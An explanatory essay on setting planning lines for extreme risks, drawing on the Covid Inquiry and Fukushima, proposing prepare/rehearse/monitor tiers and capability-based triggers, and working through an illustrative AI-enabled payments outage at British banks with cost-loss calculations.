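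A worst case is also useless if nobody acts on it. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, all four UK governments knew that up to 80 percent of the population could be infected in the worst case, yet February 2020 was "a lost month".

### Fukushima and the second line

Nuclear engineers use two lines. A plant must withstand the events in its design basis without serious damage. For anything worse, which they call a beyond-design-basis event, the operator needs ways to limit the damage, such as portable pumps and spare power supplies.

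The designers of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant allowed for a tsunami of about 3 metres, and its owner, TEPCO, later raised this to nearly 6 metres. In 2008, TEPCO's calculations suggested that waves could reach more than 15 metres, but the company decided it needed further studies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that TEPCO took no interim measures and that the regulator didn't require it to act promptly, according to International Business Times. In March 2011, a wave of about 14 metres flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

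TEPCO drew the first line too low and also left its backups exposed to the same wave. The wave disabled the cooling pumps and most of the backup generators and batteries, many of which were in basements. An IAEA mission found too few layers of protection against tsunamis. Operators also lost many of their instruments and had little idea what was happening inside the reactors. SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report* summarises the lesson that safety layers need to be independent enough to keep one event from defeating them all. One air-cooled generator on higher ground survived, and operators used it to cool reactors 5 and 6.

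TEPCO didn't need a precise probability to apply the cost-loss rule. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the disaster would cost ¥21.5 trillion. If raising some generators and sealing the battery rooms had cost ¥10 billion and prevented half of that loss, the work would have been worth doing if the probability of such a disaster over the plant's remaining life was above about one in 1,100. TEPCO should have moved a few generators without waiting for better studies, though it might reasonably have waited for them before building a 15-metre sea wall.

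### Three tiers

A planner can combine these ideas by sorting responses into three tiers instead of accepting or rejecting whole scenarios.

| Tier | When to use it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully | The probability is above the measure's break-even | Buy the measure and test that it works |
| Rehearse | The damage would exceed what any affordable measure can prevent | Practise decisions and a minimum service |
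| Monitor | The probability is below the break-even, but a warning would come in time | Choose a signal, an action and someone responsible for both |

One scenario can appear in all three tiers. A bank might buy a backup of its accounts, rehearse for an attack that also corrupts the backup, and monitor whether it needs a full standby system.

The monitoring tier is the easiest to abuse because putting a measure there takes almost no resources. It only makes sense if the warning would leave enough time to act. If a bank needs nine months to install a defence and the signal would give it only six, waiting for the signal is the same as deciding not to prepare. The bank should either act now or pay to shorten the installation time.

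### When to move the line, and who should do it

A planning team can agree in advance which measurements will lead it to move the line, so that nobody has to argue for the change during a crisis. For AI cyberattacks, a trigger might be an open-weight model completing a simulated attack that only closed models could complete before.

However, measurements often come late. METR says it may not measure a model for some time after its release and may skip some models. A team therefore needs a default, such as assuming that a leading model has reached the trigger if nobody has published a result within 60 days. It should make the same assumption if a model has saturated the test.

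The team also has to decide how to treat uncertainty in the result. The upper bound of METR's revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central figure. At a four-month doubling time, a trigger based on an upper bound that high would go off about five months earlier than one based on the central figure, but it would also produce more false alarms.

A trigger can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) gives the expected yearly cost of relying on a warning, as a share of the loss:

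α × [H × s + F × (1 − s)] + s × (1 − H)

α is the cost-loss ratio, s is how often the event happens, H is the share of events the warning catches, and F is how often it goes off when there is no event. Suppose emergency measures cost £5 million and would avoid a £50 million loss that happens in 5 percent of years. The warning catches 80 percent of events and goes off in 10 percent of the other years. Relying on it costs about £1.2 million a year, compared with £2.5 million for never acting and £5 million for always acting. Yet 70 percent of its alarms are false. An organisation that abandons a trigger after two false alarms may be throwing away a good one.

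Between triggers, the team needs regular reviews at intervals shorter than the doubling time. Harper Macleod, a Scottish law firm, notes that the Covid Inquiry recommended reassessing Britain's emergency strategy at least every three years. That may be enough for pandemics, but it is too slow for AI, as is the three-year cycle of banks' penetration tests. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows only about 1.7-fold between quarterly reviews.

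Supervisors can't run a full stress test every quarter. Claims Journal reported in October 2026 that the Bank of England's private-markets exercise would not finish until 2027, and that worries about AI and finance had widened since it began. It is more practical to keep the scenario's story for a year or more and update a few numbers each quarter, such as how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier and how soon the first attack follows a flaw's publication. Business Quarter describes a forum, set up by the Bank in July, of regulators, the National Cyber Security Centre and financial firms with access to advanced models. Its members would be well placed to supply those numbers.

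Whoever pays for preparation should not control the line. TEPCO estimated the height of the waves and would also have paid for the defences. Britain's health department designed the disease scenarios and led the preparations for them. Each organisation had a reason to be satisfied with its own estimate, though this does not prove that either acted in bad faith.

Supervisors shouldn't have sole control of the line either, because they are tempted to draw it too widely. A supervisor or central risk team could set the scenario and its probability, while the firms estimate the costs and propose cheaper measures. Firms should be able to challenge a probability with evidence, and the supervisor should publish its reply. A trigger should move the line outwards at once, but moving it back should require a review. A mistaken trigger usually leads to a few months of unnecessary work.

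### A payments outage from start to finish

Suppose a British supervisor is planning for the outage in the earlier reverse stress test, which disrupts payments at three large banks for five days. The costs and probabilities here are illustrative. The supervisor estimates that the outage would cost the country £2 billion, of which the banks would bear £300 million.

The scenario has to last 15 months. With AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, the jump formula makes the cyber time horizon of attackers' models about nine times as long by the end without a jump, or about 18 times as long with a jump of one doubling. The supervisor uses the larger figure in the exercise.

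The supervisor then updates the probability. The earlier estimate was 1.2 percent a year, made up of 0.5 percent for an attack on a shared supplier, 0.4 for a rushed repair and 0.3 for a fault in the banks' own AI. The attack estimate assumed a 50 percent chance that attackers would become three times as fast. If the reviewers' past errors resemble those of the forecasting team above, shifting that chance by half the average error raises it to about 70 percent. The supervisor doesn't change the steps from capability to damage, so the attack estimate rises to 0.7 percent and the total to 1.4. Because these are rough guesses, the supervisor works with a range of 0.3 to 4 percent.

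| Measure | Yearly cost | Loss avoided | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rehearsal | £0.5 million | £200 million | 0.25% |
| Separate copies of the accounts | £6 million | £1.2 billion | 0.5% |
| Full standby system, in addition to the copies | £60 million | A further £500 million | 12% |

The rehearsal is worth its cost across the whole range. At a 1.4 percent annual chance of an outage, the copies would save an average of about £17 million a year, nearly three times what they cost, so the supervisor puts them in the top tier. If the copies reduce the banks' own losses in the same proportion as everyone else's, they save the banks £180 million in an outage, and the banks' shareholders break even at an annual chance of 3.3 percent. The banks may well refuse to pay, so the supervisor will probably have to require the copies.

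Before doing so, the supervisor looks for futures in which the copies would fail. The copies work after an attack, a rushed repair or a fire, but not if they run on the same supplier's software or if the banks overwrite good records with corrupted ones before anyone notices. The requirement therefore specifies software from a different supplier and 30 days of older versions.

The rehearsal should be harsher than the scenario that banks fully prepare for. In the rehearsal, criminals steal the best closed model in its first week, and eight banks lose payment services for two weeks. The industry can build on its October 2026 simulation of a global cloud provider's failure, which Business Quarter reported.

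The standby system goes into the monitoring tier, but a longer time horizon alone isn't enough to trigger it. Even if attackers were certain to become three times as fast, the probability of the attack route would rise only to 1 percent and the total to 1.7 percent, far below the 12 percent needed. The total reaches 12 percent only if the later steps also become more likely, for example if criminals have an 80 percent chance of getting the capability before the banks adapt and a 60 percent chance of breaking into the supplier. The right signals are therefore a model that reliably beats a simulated network with active defenders, or a real attack that shuts down a shared supplier for days.

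A standby system might take 18 months to build, and neither signal would give that much warning. The supervisor could ask the banks to spend £2 million now on a design and a contract with a builder, which might reduce the wait to six months. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about that long, a laboratory result from a closed model would give just enough warning. If the lag has shrunk to four months by the next quarterly review, the warning would be too short, and the supervisor would have to decide again whether to start building.
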